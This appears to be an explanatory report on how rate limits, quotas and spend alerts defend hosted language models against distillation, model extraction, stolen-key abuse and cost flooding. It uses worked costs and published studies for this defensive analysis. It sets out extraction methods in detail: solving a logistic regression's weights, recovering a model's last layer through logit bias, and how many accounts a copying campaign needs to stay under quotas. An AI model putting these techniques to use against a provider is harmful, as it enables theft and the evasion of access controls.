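# Token rate limits, customer quotas and billing alerts as defences against model extraction and API abuse

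## Hosted models, metered use and the kinds of abuse at issue

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable AI models on computers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, but the customer never holds the model itself. This protects the model only partly, because customers can keep the answers, and enough answers make good training material for a rival model. Providers also charge for every answer, so someone who gets into another customer's account can spend that customer's money.

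Providers limit how much each customer can use, and many warn customers when their spending rises. They do this to share out computing power, spare customers a surprise bill and hinder abuse. People disagree about how well these controls protect against copying and theft.

### One request and its price

A hypothetical company sells summaries of legal contracts. When a lawyer uploads a contract to its website, the company's server puts the text into a request, attaches an API key and sends the request to the model provider. The key is a secret string that works roughly like a password, except that software presents it. It also identifies the account the request belongs to. Under OpenAI's *API Overview*, usage counts towards an organisation and, within it, a project. The key is a "bearer" credential, meaning the provider serves whoever presents it. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep keys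 on their servers and out of browsers and apps, where strangers could read them.

The provider checks the key and the account's limits, then runs the model. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. The provider counts input and output tokens, charges more for output, and returns the counts with the answer. Many models first write out the steps of their working, known as a reasoning trace, which providers often hide or summarise. These tokens still count towards usage, and OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* gives this as one reason why the visible length of an answer does not show its full token use.

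The customer can also check a dashboard that breaks usage down by project, key or model. Recent activity may take a while to appear. If several programs share one key, that key's total may not show which of them sent a given request.

Suppose each contract runs to 6,000 words (8,000 tokens) and each summary to 600 (800 tokens). The company uses Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced Anthropic model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One summary costs 2.4 cents. For 10,000 contracts in a month, the invoice looks like this:

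| Line item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 80 million × $2 per million | $160 |
| Output tokens | 8 million × $10 per million | $80 |
| Total | | $240 |

The same work on a stronger model, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, would cost four times as much.

### Limits, alerts and caps

The contract company is one tenant, meaning one of the many customers that share the service. A tenant can be an organisation, a project or an account, but it is usually not a person. OpenAI, for example, sets its limits for organisations and projects, not individual users, so the lawyers who use the company's website have no limits of their own unless the company imposes them.

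A rate limit caps use over a short time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows a customer on the entry-level "Start" tier up to 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute with Sonnet 5.5. Requests beyond these limits get an error message. At the prices above, a customer constantly using the full token allowance would spend $8 a minute, or about $345,600 in a 30-day month. The contract company spends $240, so a rate limit high enough for its busiest moments would still allow a ruinous bill.

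A quota caps a customer's total use over a longer period, in tokens or in dollars. Mistral's *Usage limits* lists both tokens per minute and tokens per month. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on the next and $200,000 on the one above that.

A billing alert is a message that goes out when spending passes a set level. By itself it stops nothing. A spending cap is a level at which the service stops serving the account. OpenAI's *Spend limits* draws the line in just this way: at a "spend alert" the customer gets a notification and traffic continues, while at a "hard spend limit" requests fail. (Enforcement lags a little, so the final bill can slightly exceed the cap.)

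The terms overlap, since a dollar quota that halts the service is also a spending cap. It still matters who sets the limit, because a provider sets its quota for a whole class of customers, while a customer can set a cap to fit its own budget. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, OpenAI returns one error code for the provider's quota, another for the customer's cap and a third when prepaid credit runs out.

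The differences affect the invoice when something goes wrong. Suppose a thief gets the contract company's key at 2 a.m. on the 11th of the month, when the company has spent $80, and uses it at the full $8 a minute. Nobody at the company checks the account until 9 a.m.

| Control in force | What happens overnight | Month's spending at 9 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit alone | The thief runs at $8 a minute for seven hours | $3,440 |
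| Rate limit and a billing alert at $300 | An email goes out at about 2:27; the thief carries on | $3,440 |
| Rate limit and the company's own spending cap of $400 | Requests fail from about 2:40 | About $400 |
| Rate limit and the provider's quota of $500 | Requests fail from about 2:52 | About $500 |

These calculations leave out the company's own overnight traffic and Anthropic's separate limit on sudden jumps in use, but neither changes the comparison much. The alert saves money only if someone reads it and acts. The cap works while everyone is asleep, but from 2:40 the lawyers get errors too, until the company raises the limit or the month ends. OpenAI warns customers about this, and it is a fair reason for a business to prefer an alert.

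### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means querying a model to reproduce its parameters (the learned numbers inside it) or its behaviour. *Model Extraction*, by the American research institute RAND, gives the example of an attacker who faces no rate limit, collects thousands of questions and answers, and uses them to train a copycat model for a fraction of the original cost.

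Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models as gathering prompts, having the teacher answer them and training the student on the resulting pairs. Reasoning traces are especially valuable because the student can learn from them how to break down a problem as well as what to answer. Any protection that rate limits and quotas provide comes from shrinking the copier's query budget, the number of requests it can make.

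Writers often use "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" interchangeably, as Lawfare does. The software security non-profit OWASP makes a finer distinction. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in its list of security risks, separates collecting outputs to rebuild part of a model from using a model to write training data for a different one.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Even the US security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American models on an industrial scale called distillation legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. It becomes illegitimate when the owner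 of the teacher model forbids it, typically in the terms of service. The same training procedure may therefore be routine or a breach of contract, depending on the teacher, and a provider cannot tell from a single request for a summary or a piece of code what the customer will do with the answer.

### Four abuses on one usage chart

Several kinds of abuse can produce the same rise in daily token use as a successful product launch. Any rule that flags heavy use will therefore flag some honest customers. The rule's false positive rate is the share of honest traffic that it wrongly flags.

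**Copying through paid accounts.** Someone copying a model opens an account, pays the bills on time and trains another model on the answers. No customer loses money, but the provider may lose revenue and its lead over competitors. Only the provider is in a position to notice, and to it the copier looks like a good customer. Billing alerts don't help because they go to the account holder, who is the one doing the copying.

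**Copying through fraudulent accounts.** The copier uses false identities, often because the provider has banned it or does not serve its country. It may buy access from a proxy network, a reseller that passes many users' requests through accounts it controls. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and CyberScoop reported that US agencies have since called such campaigns the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. The copier still pays, though usually through the reseller, and the copying again harms the provider. Other tenants see nothing unusual. The provider may also miss the copying if it looks at one account at a time, since each account's usage can stay modest and the proxy network can mix the copier's requests with those of unrelated users. Evidence of copying appears when the provider compares accounts.

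In **stolen-key abuse**, a thief runs a model on someone else's credentials. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described the practice in 2024 and called it "LLMjacking". In the case it studied, intruders broke into a system running vulnerable web software, took cloud credentials and used a script that could test such credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig concluded that they meant to sell the access while the account's owner paid, and estimated that the charges could exceed $46,000 a day in the worst case. A developer at a small Mexican firm that normally spent $180 a month later reported charges of $82,314 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, and Google's first reply suggested that the charges would stand. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers have found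 cases above $100,000 in a single day.

The victim usually pays, but not always. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that thieves used $600,000 of credits on a key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for its tokens, so the loss presumably fell on whoever supplied them.

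Unlike in the copying cases, the customer can find traces of theft in the usage recorded under its own key. The contents of the requests may be harder to recover. Sysdig found that the standard log on Amazon's cloud recorded each call but not the prompt or the answer, unless the customer had switched on further logging, and that the intruders checked that setting. Sysdig also thought the intruders might have wanted the model's answers as training data. If so, a stolen key can also be used to copy a model at the victim's expense.

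In a **flooding** attack, the attacker runs up a service's costs without stealing anything. Someone who wanted to hurt the contract company could upload junk contracts to its website all night, and the company's server would send each one to the model under its own valid key, at the company's expense. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". The company has the best view of the attack because it can see which visitors are uploading what, while the model provider sees only heavy use by one tenant with a valid key. This is why OpenAI advises businesses to set usage limits for individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

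There are five main views on how to respond. OWASP and RAND favour capping volume through rate limits and quotas on each customer. Others emphasise monitoring usage and spending: Sysdig recommends usage alerts, and OpenAI suggests setting spend alerts early enough to investigate unexpected traffic. Anthropic is the main proponent of looking for patterns across accounts. A fourth approach is to make a model's answers less useful to someone trying to copy it. Academic groups have proposed several ways to do this, and Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already summarise their models' reasoning. Libon and colleagues also warn that a defence whose protection is overstated may be worse than none. The fifth view is that policing copying is not worthwhile.

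## How querying copies a model, and how much output it takes

A token cap hinders a copier only if it takes effect before the copier has enough answers, and how many are enough depends on what the copier wants. Researchers have reproduced simple statistical models exactly with an average of 41 queries, and have used 1,000 worked answers to make a language model much better at competition mathematics. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in one campaign against its models.

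### Solving for a small model's parameters

Early work on model extraction dealt with models far simpler than today's chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked prediction services like those Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML then offered. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and users could send the model new cases and get predictions, sometimes for a fee.

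Many of these models were logistic regressions. A logistic regression takes *d* numbers that describe a case, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. It then turns the total, *z*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model consists of the *d* weights and the constant, so a copier has *d* + 1 unknowns to find. Inverting the formula gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer that includes an exact probability provides one linear equation in those unknowns. The copier can solve for all of them with *d* + 1 answers, as long as no query is a combination of the others.

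Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan from two inputs, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The copier sends it three invented applicants:

| Income | Debt | Answer (p) | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.7% | −3.0 |

When income and debt are both zero, the total equals the constant, which is therefore −2.0. Each $10,000 of income raises the total by 0.5 and each $10,000 of debt lowers it by 1.0, so the weights are 0.5 and −1.0. The person copying the model can now calculate, without paying for another query, that someone with an income of $60,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 1 − 2 = 0, which means a 50% chance of repaying.

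Tramèr and colleagues copied models with as many as 112 inputs by querying them. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Two somewhat larger models on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and under three minutes each. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. The amount of training data did not affect the number of queries needed to copy a model. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because its equations are not linear, but 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on more than 99.9% of test cases.

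No usable quota would prevent a theft that takes 41 queries. Withholding the probabilities helped, because a copier who gets only a yes or a no has to search for the boundary between the two. For some types of model, this took up to 100 times as many queries. Even so, the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Reading off the last layer of a language model

Large language models are harder to copy this way because they have far more parameters, they take tokens as input instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust in small steps, and their services return scores of limited precision. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered one layer of OpenAI models through the ordinary API.

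A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Just before scoring, its working state is a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce the scores. The vocabulary is much bigger than the width. The largest of Meta's first Llama models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. Each of its 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 numbers, much as a paint shop mixes thousands of shades from a few pigments.

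An attacker who can see the scores a model gives to every possible next token can work out the model's width, *h*. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and records the full list of scores for each. After about *h* lists, each new one is a combination of those already collected, and a singular value decomposition shows where this happens. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The same calculation also yields the weights of the last layer, multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

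Commercial services did not return scores for every token. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens, but it also accepted a "logit bias", which raised or lowered the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could push four unlikely tokens into the top five beside a fixed reference token, read their scores, and move on to the next four. In this basic version of the attack, a model with a width of 2,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 2,000 × 50,000 / 4 = 25 million queries.

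Each query is only a few tokens long, which keeps the cost down. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found the width of a small model called ada for $1 and recovered its whole last layer for $4. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 or $800, depending on the version. They estimated that recovering its last layer would cost ten times as much, and did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

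A monthly quota in dollars would have done little to stop an attack this cheap. A cap on the number of requests would have slowed it, since 25 million requests take more than four days at 4,000 a minute, Anthropic's entry-level limit today. The providers changed their interfaces instead. According to the team's companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack still works with logit bias alone, but costs about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. Libon and colleagues note that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities as well.

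In the 65-billion-parameter Llama model above, the stolen layer would contain about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the rest of the model is not linear. Anyone who wants the whole model's abilities has to train an imitation.

### Distillation step by step

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a distillation in unusual detail. The researchers were openly studying how little data it takes to make a model reason well. They queried their teacher model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, through Google's API, and someone copying a model would follow much the same steps.

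To choose prompts, they first gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly on mathematics, with some on science, law and logic. A copier without ready-made collections has to write prompts or get a model to write them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (posting as natolambert) says that creating prompts is often the hardest part of the work today, especially when each prompt needs a software environment for the model to act in.

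The team then sent each question to the teacher and saved both the reasoning trace and the answer. Google's service still showed its traces at the time. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google later hid them, probably for fear of distillation.

The team removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581 examples. It then dropped every question that either of two open models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these it chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring long traces. It did not require correct answers, because it cared more about the process of reasoning than about the result, and by its own grading only 53.6% of the 1,000 were right.

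The last step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on finished examples. The student, an open model with 32 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, learned to predict the 1,000 traces and answers token by token. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

Of all this work, the provider can meter only the requests to the teacher. Libon and colleagues base their account of the attacker on that fact. They separate the copier's query budget, Q, from its data budget, D, which is the number of distinct prompts it has. They don't count filtering, cleaning or training, because these happen on the copier's own computers and the provider cannot limit them. In the Gemini case, Q and D were both about 59,000 and the student trained on 1,000 examples, so the number of requests was about 59 times the size of the training set.

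A copier may be able to make more requests than it has prompts, in which case it can ask again where the teacher got something wrong. If it has too few requests to send every prompt, it has to pick the best ones. In tests on school mathematics problems, Libon and colleagues found that asking again made almost no difference when the teacher answered normally, but helped a good deal when the provider had deliberately degraded the answers.

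Usage limits do not affect D, which depends on the copier's own effort and skill in finding prompts. That skill also reduces the number of requests needed. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their questions on open models only after paying for the teacher's answers. If they had tested first, they would have needed only about half as many answers.

### Six attacks at three budgets

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how much a copy improves as the query budget grows. It compares six published extraction methods under matched conditions. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the student was the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker saw only text. All six methods got 1,000 queries, and four also ran with 100 and with 10,000.

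The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the student directly on the teacher's answers. SODA adds a round in which the student learns to prefer the teacher's answer to one of its own. LoRD and GAD also use the student's own answers, but their training is more elaborate. Model Leeching puts each question into a template and keeps only the answer. QEDKS starts from three seed questions and expands them through templates and follow-ups. The other methods use a shared pool of prompts, of which 80% are real chat requests and the rest come from public question sets.

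Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They measured fidelity by comparing the student's answers with the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts, using a text-similarity score where 1 means a perfect match and a value near 0 means the answers are barely more alike than unrelated texts.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
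| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| LoRD | – | 57.4% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.8% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Going from 100 to 10,000 queries raised accuracy by 0.6 points at best and lowered it by more than five at worst. Fidelity fell for three of the four methods. The share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's answers also rose from 12% to 46%.

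The student may have had most of this accuracy before training, so the result probably doesn't show that 100 queries give a copier everything it needs, which would leave rate limits offering little protection. The paper gives no score for the student at that point, and the student was already a finished chat model from the same family as its teacher. SeqKD adjusted the student once for every 32 examples, so 100 queries amount to three or four small adjustments, and the resulting "copy" can hardly differ from the original student. The decline at 10,000 may owe as much to the training as to the data, because the researchers did not retune the size of the trainable add-on for each budget. The safer conclusion is that extra answers do little for a copier whose student has little left to learn from them, or whose training recipe is poor.

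The choice of models also affects which method does better. In another part of the study, Liu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student that had no prior chat training. With 1,000 queries and no defence, QEDKS reached 63.3% and SeqKD 57.6%, whereas SeqKD scored higher on the Llama models.

### When a thousand examples are enough

The Gemini experiment has a score from before training, and the gain from copying is clear. The table uses figures that Muennighoff and colleagues collected for several student models with 32 billion parameters. AIME is an American contest for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

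| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Training on a thousand examples raised the student's score on AIME, which has only 30 problems, from 8 right answers to 15. Making the model think for longer at test time added two more. Training on 800 times as many examples, from a different teacher, gave about seven more right answers than training on the thousand. On the other two tests, the larger set added less than 6 points. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B trained on the same number of examples from different teachers but scored 20 points apart on AIME, so the number of examples alone is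 a poor predictor of the score.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over training on the 1,000 they had selected. When they picked 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, the AIME score was around 30% lower on average.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 examples. Their student model scored 57.1% on AIME, against 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as much data. They argue that a modern student has already learned the mathematics in its original training, and that a few good demonstrations teach it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. If they are right, the number of examples needed depends more on what the student has already learned than on how hard the task is. Someone copying a model could therefore acquire a narrow skill from very few answers,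 if their own model is strong enough.

Finding those 817 examples took a lot of work, however. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a small model could solve, and then ran stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on the rest several times to find the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that anyone can run, so no provider's quota limited the screening. If the screening had required a hosted model, it would have taken far more than 817 requests.

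### Why real campaigns run to millions

In the three Chinese campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, DeepSeek ran more than 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. These companies presumably knew about the small-data results, which DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models had helped make possible, but they had several reasons to ask for so much more.

The amount of output needed depends partly on how many skills are being copied. A thousand mathematics problems teach a student model to reason about mathematics and neighbouring subjects. According to Anthropic, Moonshot wanted coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and computer operation. Each of these needs its own examples. natolambert puts a typical set for supervised fine-tuning at around a million prompts. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each,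 or 4 billion tokens in total, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model, was 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects considers ten times that very reasonable.

Broad ability is also harder to pass on. Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 reduced the computing its student models needed by several orders of magnitude on one mathematics benchmark, but by something more like several-fold across a wide range of tasks, though it calls the evidence patchy. Small student models lose the most. On AIME, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%.

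Another reason is that a single training example may take many exchanges to produce. An AI agent that fixes a bug reads a file, edits it, runs a test and tries again, and each step may be a separate request. Anthropic does not say how it counted exchanges. If a typical task took 50 requests and each counted as an exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks. Copiers also use a strong model to clean up and rewrite material they already have. Interconnects describes most distillation as work of this kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

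Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what the best models can do. The student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The student has to produce the attempts itself, but the teacher can still write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic says some copiers wanted tens of thousands of tasks. Grading uses up requests quickly. Ten thousand tasks with 16 attempts each would need 160,000 gradings, slightly more than the minimum Anthropic reported for DeepSeek's whole campaign.

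DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that these grades fed a live reinforcement-learning run, because the access was spread so widely, and he considers 150,000 exchanges barely enough for a substantial experiment. He also argues more generally that fine-tuning on copied answers only begins a long process, most of which the copier has to carry out with its own computing power. If he is right, a copier needs the teacher model's answers mostly at the start, and further answers of the same sort become less and less useful.

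### One campaign in tokens and dollars

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length, so any cost estimate has to assume one. At 2,000 output tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 26 billion tokens, which would cost $260,000 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $10 per million. The table prices other collections at the same rate and ignores the cost of input. It includes R1 only for scale, since DeepSeek was copying its own model and did not pay anyone for the output.

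| Collection | Answers | Output tokens each | Total output tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Gemini answers behind s1 | 59,029 | 2,000 (assumed) | 118 million | $1,180 |
| DeepSeek's campaign | 150,000 | 2,000 (assumed) | 300 million | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillation | 800,000 | 5,000 | 4 billion | $40,000 |
| Moonshot's campaign | 3.4 million | 2,000 (assumed) | 6.8 billion | $68,000 |
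| MiniMax's campaign | 13 million | 2,000 (assumed) | 26 billion | $260,000 |

The assumption may well be too low for MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 130 to 325 billion tokens for this campaign, which would cost $1.3 million to $3.25 million if they were all output. But an agent's requests usually include a long history of earlier steps, which is billed as input at a fifth of the output price, so the actual bill would be lower. Copying Claude Fable 5.2 instead would quadruple the bill.

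These sums are probably within reach of any company that trains large models, so the price alone is a weak deterrent. Account limits can be a bigger obstacle. At Anthropic's entry-level rate limit for Sonnet 5.5, a single account could produce 26 billion tokens in 45 days of constant use. But its $500 monthly quota would stop it after 50 million tokens, or 25,000 exchanges, so producing all 26 billion within a month would take 520 such accounts. A customer two tiers up, with a quota of $200,000 a month, could produce that many alone in under six weeks. Copying a narrow skill takes far less output. Three entry-level accounts could collect the 59,029 answers gathered for s1 in a month without any reaching its quota.

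## The case for capping each customer's tokens

A token cap limits how many tokens an account can use, whatever the intent of whoever is using it. A company copying a model, a thief with a stolen key and a program stuck in a loop all request large numbers of answers. Most other defences depend on telling them apart from an honest customer with a lot of work, but copiers can't avoid a cap by making their requests look ordinary.

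OWASP argues that attempts to disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone its model all depend on the application letting people run the model too much and with too little control. It calls this weakness "unbounded consumption" and lists 15 remedies. One is to set rate limits and user quotas, and several others also restrict how much work a user can demand, for example by limiting input size and the number of queued tasks.

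RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes model extraction as relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits, and rates the consequences for the model's owner as high. But RAND's support for caps is weaker than this suggests. Its table of security controls, *Operate*, lists request caps as a defence against resource exhaustion and denial of service, but not model theft. For model theft, it lists controls such as restricting access and monitoring for misuse. RAND's shorter list, *Baseline Security Controls*, omits request caps.

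Providers would need caps even if nobody copied models, because their processors are limited and one customer's overnight job could slow the service for everyone else. OpenAI says it sets rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests, and it doesn't mention copying. Since providers need the limits anyway, any protection against copying costs them little extra.

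### Why requests are the wrong unit

OWASP and RAND both word their advice in terms of requests. OWASP, for example, recommends restricting how many requests a single source can make in a given time. That suits an ordinary website, where one page takes about as much computing to serve as another, but requests to a language model vary far more in how much computing they need.

A short reply to an email might take 200 output tokens, while a hard mathematics problem with a long reasoning trace might take 20,000. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's output price, the first costs 0.2 cents and the second 20 cents, so a cap of 1,000 requests a day would allow $2 of output for calls of the first kind and $200 for calls of the second. The cap would stop an honest customer who answers 5,000 emails a day, using a million tokens, but would let a copier collect 1,000 long reasoning traces, using 20 million. Muennighoff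 and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 examples.

Customers can also put several tasks into one request. OpenAI recommends this to anyone who has reached the request limit but still has tokens to spare.

Most providers limit both requests and tokens, and the token limit usually takes effect first. Anthropic's entry-level limits for Sonnet 5.5 are 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer reaches the token limit after 2,000 calls of 200 output tokens each, or after 20 calls of 20,000. The request limit matters only when answers average fewer than 100 tokens. It is still useful against copying, because the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models needed millions of requests of only a few tokens each. But some models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, have no request limit, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

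### The token bucket and the sliding window

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, an algorithm that comes from computer networking. The bucket holds permits and refills at a steady rate, and each request uses some of them up. (Network engineers call the permits "tokens", which is confusing here. In this case one permit covers one token of text.)

The algorithm has two fixed settings, the bucket's capacity *B* and its refill rate *r* per second, and it keeps a running balance *b*. Suppose a request that costs *c* tokens arrives *t* seconds after the last one:

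1. Add the refill since then, without going over the capacity, so that *b* becomes the smaller of *B* and *b* + *rt*.
2. If *c* is no greater than *b*, admit the request and subtract *c* from *b*.
3. Otherwise, refuse the request and leave *b* unchanged.

A sliding window adds up the tokens a customer has used in, say, the last 60 seconds, and admits a request only if the new total stays within the limit.

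The table shows both methods applied to the same six requests, with a limit of 60,000 tokens a minute, so the bucket has *B* = 60,000 and *r* = 1,000. The comparison assumes that the service knows in advance how many tokens each request will use in total.

| Time | Request | Balance before | Token bucket | Balance after | Used in last 60 seconds | Sliding window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
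| 0 s | 20,000 | 60,000 | Admits | 40,000 | 0 | Admits |
| 5 s | 40,000 | 45,000 | Admits | 5,000 | 20,000 | Admits |
| 10 s | 20,000 | 10,000 | Refuses | 10,000 | 60,000 | Refuses |
| 20 s | 20,000 | 20,000 | Admits | 0 | 60,000 | Refuses |
| 25 s | 200 | 5,000 | Admits | 4,800 | 60,000 | Refuses |
| 60 s | 20,000 | 39,800 | Admits | 19,800 | 40,000 | Admits |

Over any period of *T* seconds, the bucket admits at most *B* + *rT* tokens. In the first 20 seconds of the example above, it admitted 80,000, exactly that maximum. A customer who starts with a full bucket can use 120,000 tokens in the first minute, twice the stated limit. The sliding window allows at most 60,000 in any 60 seconds, but a customer who uses the allowance quickly may then have to wait most of a minute, even for a 200-token request. The window also has to store the time and size of each recent request, whereas the bucket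 stores only a balance and a time.

Some companies put a gateway, software that can apply their own limits, between their programs and the model provider. Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* describes a gateway that offers both bucket and sliding-window limits. Traefik recommends the bucket for customers whose traffic comes in bursts and the sliding window for strict budgets.

For a copier who runs for weeks, the choice makes little difference to the total, because the initial burst of *B* tokens is tiny compared with the *rT* tokens that the refill rate allows over that time.

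A third method is a fixed window, in which the count returns to zero at set times. Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies, resets its token count every minute. Under a limit of 60,000 tokens a minute, a customer could use the whole allowance in the last second of one minute and again in the first second of the next. Microsoft limits the number of requests more evenly, by checking it over periods of one or ten seconds.

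Real services also differ from the textbook in how they treat refused requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a refused request uses up more of its limit.

### Charging for an answer before it exists

The limiter has to compare the tokens a request will use with the bucket's balance before admitting it, but nobody knows how long the model's answer will be until it is finished. A yes-or-no question may produce a single word or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

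One solution is for the service to reserve an estimated number of tokens from the customer's allowance when a request arrives, then replace the estimate with the actual count when the answer is complete. The service usually bases the estimate on max_tokens, a setting that lets the customer limit the answer's length.

According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, Bedrock first deducts the input tokens plus the full max_tokens value from the customer's quota, and refuses the request if the quota can't cover them. It adjusts the deduction periodically as the model generates output, then calculates the final deduction and returns any unused tokens to the quota. Each output token uses 5 tokens of quota for older Claude models, 10 for newer ones such as Opus 5.5, and 15 for version 4.8. These weights don't affect the bill, which covers only the tokens actually used.

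AWS gives an example with a weight of 5, in which a request has 4,000 countable input tokens and produces 1,000 output tokens:

| | High maximum | Low maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max_tokens | 32,000 | 1,250 |
| Reserved at the start | 36,000 | 5,250 |
| Charged at the end | 9,000 | 9,000 |

With the high maximum, the customer temporarily loses 27,000 tokens of quota that the request never needed. AWS re:Post, Amazon's customer help forum, describes a worse case in which the customer sets no maximum and the service defaults to the model's limit of 64,000. A request with 1,000 input tokens then reserves 65,000 tokens of quota to produce a 100-token answer. An honest customer with a quota of 200,000 tokens could run only three such requests at once.

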